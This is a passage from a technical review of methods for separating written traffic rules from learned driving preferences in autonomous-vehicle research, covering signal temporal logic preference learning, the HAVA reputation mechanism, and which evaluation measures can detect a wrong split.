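To check the driving style, Koev calculates an angle from the individual and social rewards that each driver collected. At the junction, these angles were 0°, 30° and 131° for targets of 0°, 45° and 90°. An angle above 90° means that the driver's own reward was negative overall, as happens when a car waits until time runs out. The measured angles rose with the targets but need not match them exactly, because the target sets how much the driver cares about each reward, while the measured angle reflects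 the rewards it collected. On the 7-by-7 grid, the egoistic driver's angle was −42°, as expected of a driver who doesn't care about others and gets in their way.

The social signal also combines rules with manners. On the 7-by-7 grid the other cars have right of way, so giving way is compulsory, but the signal rewards it just as it would reward a courteous driver for giving up their own right of way. Setting the angle to zero therefore removes both the courtesy and the rule. Koev acknowledges that the hand-made split and the simulated experts are limitations, and that a planned test with malicious demonstrations did not take place.

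### Written rules and learned styles

Most traffic rules are already written down, so a designer can state them explicitly and learn only the remaining preferences. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) give the example of a passenger who would like the car to roll slowly past a stop sign. The car should adapt to the passenger's other preferences but still stop.

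They write the rules in signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic to measurements such as speed and position. Each drive gets a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the drive keeps the rules and negative if it breaks them. The size of the score shows by how much. When a drive must meet two requirements, its score is the lower of the two, and personal taste enters as a positive weight on each:

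$$r = \min(w_1 r_1,\; w_2 r_2)$$

Suppose a car must stop before a line and stay below a speed limit, and its score is the smaller of the two weighted margins. Drive A stops 4 metres before the line and stays 1 metre per second below the limit. Drive B stops 2 metres before the line and stays 3 metres per second below the limit. With both weights equal to 1, A scores 1 and B scores 2. A passenger who prefers A could have weights of 0.2 and 1, which give A a score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.4. Drive C stops 1 metre past the line, so its score is at most $-w_1$. This is negative for any positive weight, so no choice of positive weights can rank C above A or B. The same argument covers more complicated formulas, because multiplying by positive weights never changes whether a score is positive or negative.

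Karagulle and colleagues tested this with eight people in two simulated scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. Each person chose one drive from each of 50 pairs, and every drive followed the rules. The method tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the one that ordered the most training pairs correctly. On pairs not used for training, it predicted 77.0% of choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing. A Bradley–Terry model predicted 75.7% and 88.4%, and a support vector machine, a standard classifier, predicted 76.7% and 88.7%. All the methods were less accurate for people who answered inconsistently when they saw the same pairs twice.

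The methods differed far more on pairs in which one drive broke the stop-sign rule. For one participant, the experimenters trained each method on the 50 law-abiding pairs and then tested it on 100 of these mixed pairs. The Bradley–Terry model ranked the law-abiding drive higher in 40% of pairs, the support vector machine in 31%, and the logical method in all of them. After training on 50 mixed pairs as well, the Bradley–Terry model reached 87% and the support vector machine 100%. The logical method's formula guarantees a perfect score with any weights, so the test mainly shows how methods without that guarantee can fail.

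The guarantee also limits what the method can learn about people. Participants never saw a rolling stop, so their choices can't show how many would have preferred one. If somebody chose a rolling stop, no weights could reproduce that choice, and the method would count it as an error. The method can also represent preferences only through the quantities in the rule's formula, such as where and when the car stops.

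The choice of formula matters even without traffic rules. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) replaced random sampling with an exact optimisation method that also accepts rankings and demonstrations. They used it to predict finishing orders in Formula 1 races at Monza, training on three earlier races and testing on the 2025 race. When they included cars that failed to start or finish, a formula with lap times ordered 85.3% of pairs correctly in both training and testing. A formula without lap times ordered 90.2% correctly in training but only 64.7% in testing.

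*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) divides norms into mandatory rules, such as speed limits, which it takes in written form, and unwritten customs, which it learns from data. It also receives a task reward that includes neither. If the agent chooses an action that breaks a mandatory rule, the system carries out the nearest permitted action instead. The agent can break a custom, but doing so lowers its *reputation*, a number $w$ between 0 and 1 that scales its reward.

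At each step, $\delta_t$ measures how well the agent's choice complied with the rules and customs, from 0 to 1. The reputation then changes to

$$w_{t+1} = \min\big\{\, w_t + \kappa\,(e^{w_t}-1) + 0.001,\;\; \delta_t \big\}$$

A violation lowers the agent's reputation immediately, while compliance restores it slowly at first and then faster, at a rate set by $\kappa$. The agent receives $w_{t+1}\,r$ when the task reward $r$ is positive and $(2-w_{t+1})\,r$ when it is negative, so a bad reputation shrinks gains and enlarges losses.

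The first test also concerns a lawn. In a 49-cell grid, the agent gets 100 for reaching a goal and −1 for any other step, and custom forbids walking on nine cells of grass. Varys and colleagues calculated the discounted return of three routes for several values of $\kappa$:

| $\kappa$ | Compliant steps to restore reputation | Shortest route, over the lawn | Longer route, over the lawn | Route round the lawn |
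|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

With $\kappa = 10$, an agent on the shortest route recovers its full reputation just as it reaches the goal, so it collects the whole reward of 100. With $\kappa = 5$, its reputation on arrival is 0.26, so it collects 26. An agent therefore loses more from a violation when a large reward follows soon after, and one that crosses the lawn early in a long trip may lose almost nothing.

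Scaling the reward also differs from subtracting a penalty when the goal is worth more. A fixed penalty of 50 for crossing would keep the agent off the shortest route when the goal is worth 100, but not when it is worth 1,000. With scaling at $\kappa = 1$, the shortest route to a goal worth 1,000 would still return only about 5, compared with about 818 for the route round the lawn.

The second test used a junction in the traffic simulator SUMO, where the agent had to give way to a crossing vehicle. The task reward favoured speed. The written rules were a limit of 50 km/h and the simulator's model of safe driving. The customs came from simulated drivers with various top speeds and accelerations, some of whom occasionally broke the speed limit. A network learned the range of speeds these drivers used at each point, and the agent lost its whole reputation if it strayed more than 1 km/h outside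 that range.

The simulated drivers took about 22 seconds to cross. The agent took about 20 seconds with $\kappa$ at 10 or 0.5, and 22.5 seconds with $\kappa$ at 0.1. At 0.1, its driving did not differ significantly from that of the simulated drivers in a statistical test. The experimenters had tried several values of $\kappa$ before finding one that gave this result, so the match partly reflects tuning.

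Varys and colleagues then removed each set of norms in turn. With only the written rules, the agent crossed in 15 seconds by accelerating abruptly to avoid waiting. With only the learned customs, it accelerated like the simulated drivers but crossed in 16 seconds without giving way. The simulated drivers stopped for crossing traffic, but the agent's only penalty for ignoring that custom was a loss of reputation. For this version, the experimenters had also turned off the simulator's safety rules and crash detection, so the comparison shows the value of enforcing a rule but gives little evidence about whether data can reveal one.

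Both ablations show that an agent can act on separate representations of its task, its rules and its customs. The experiment doesn't test whether an observer could recover these representations, because the designers supplied the task reward and the mandatory rules. It's also unclear whether the learned part contains norms, because a range of typical accelerations might reflect what drivers expect of one another or just what they find comfortable.

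### What each measure can show

These experiments used different measures of success, and most of those measures can't detect a wrong split between rules and preferences.

| Measure | Example | Can it detect a wrong split? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation accuracy | HAVA's match with simulated drivers; predicted choices at the stop sign | No, because many splits produce the same behaviour |
| Violation rate on the original task | The motorway benchmark | No, because a dislike or poor driving can also keep it low |
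| Recovery of the planted rule | The benchmark's 7-by-7 grids | Yes, for the rule |
| Transfer to a new task or new rules | GRID's change of preferred lane in Highway-Env | Yes, if the competing splits predict different behaviour |

A driver who stays at 40 metres per second because of a speed limit behaves the same as one who prefers that speed, so a method that confuses the rule with the preference can still imitate both drivers perfectly and never break the limit. Removing the limit would distinguish the two drivers, because only the first would have a reason to change speed.

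Recovering a planted rule is a weaker test when the method already knows the reward, as in Liu and colleagues' grids, because it only has to find the rule. In a harder test, the experimenters would plant both a rule and a preference and reveal neither. Liu and colleagues already trained one of the drivers needed for this, an agent with the same task reward as the law-abiding agent but no limit, but they used it only to show that the limits affected behaviour. An observer could infer a reward and a limit from the law-abiding agent's drives, then use the inferred reward to predict how the unrestricted agent would drive.

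GRID's lane test comes closest to testing transfer in traffic, but GRID had learned from the agents' rewards as well as their driving. The SYMPLEX case study also applied learned rules to a new road grid, but gives no numerical results.

Researchers cannot check a rule recovered from human drivers against a planted one, but they can still test whether a method's predictions transfer to new conditions. They could record the same drivers before and after a speed limit changes, fit the method to the first set of recordings and test its predictions on the second. The highD recordings are unsuitable for this test because the roads had no speed limit. Any maximum speed inferred from them would have to reflect something else, such as caution, habit or the speed of the car in front.
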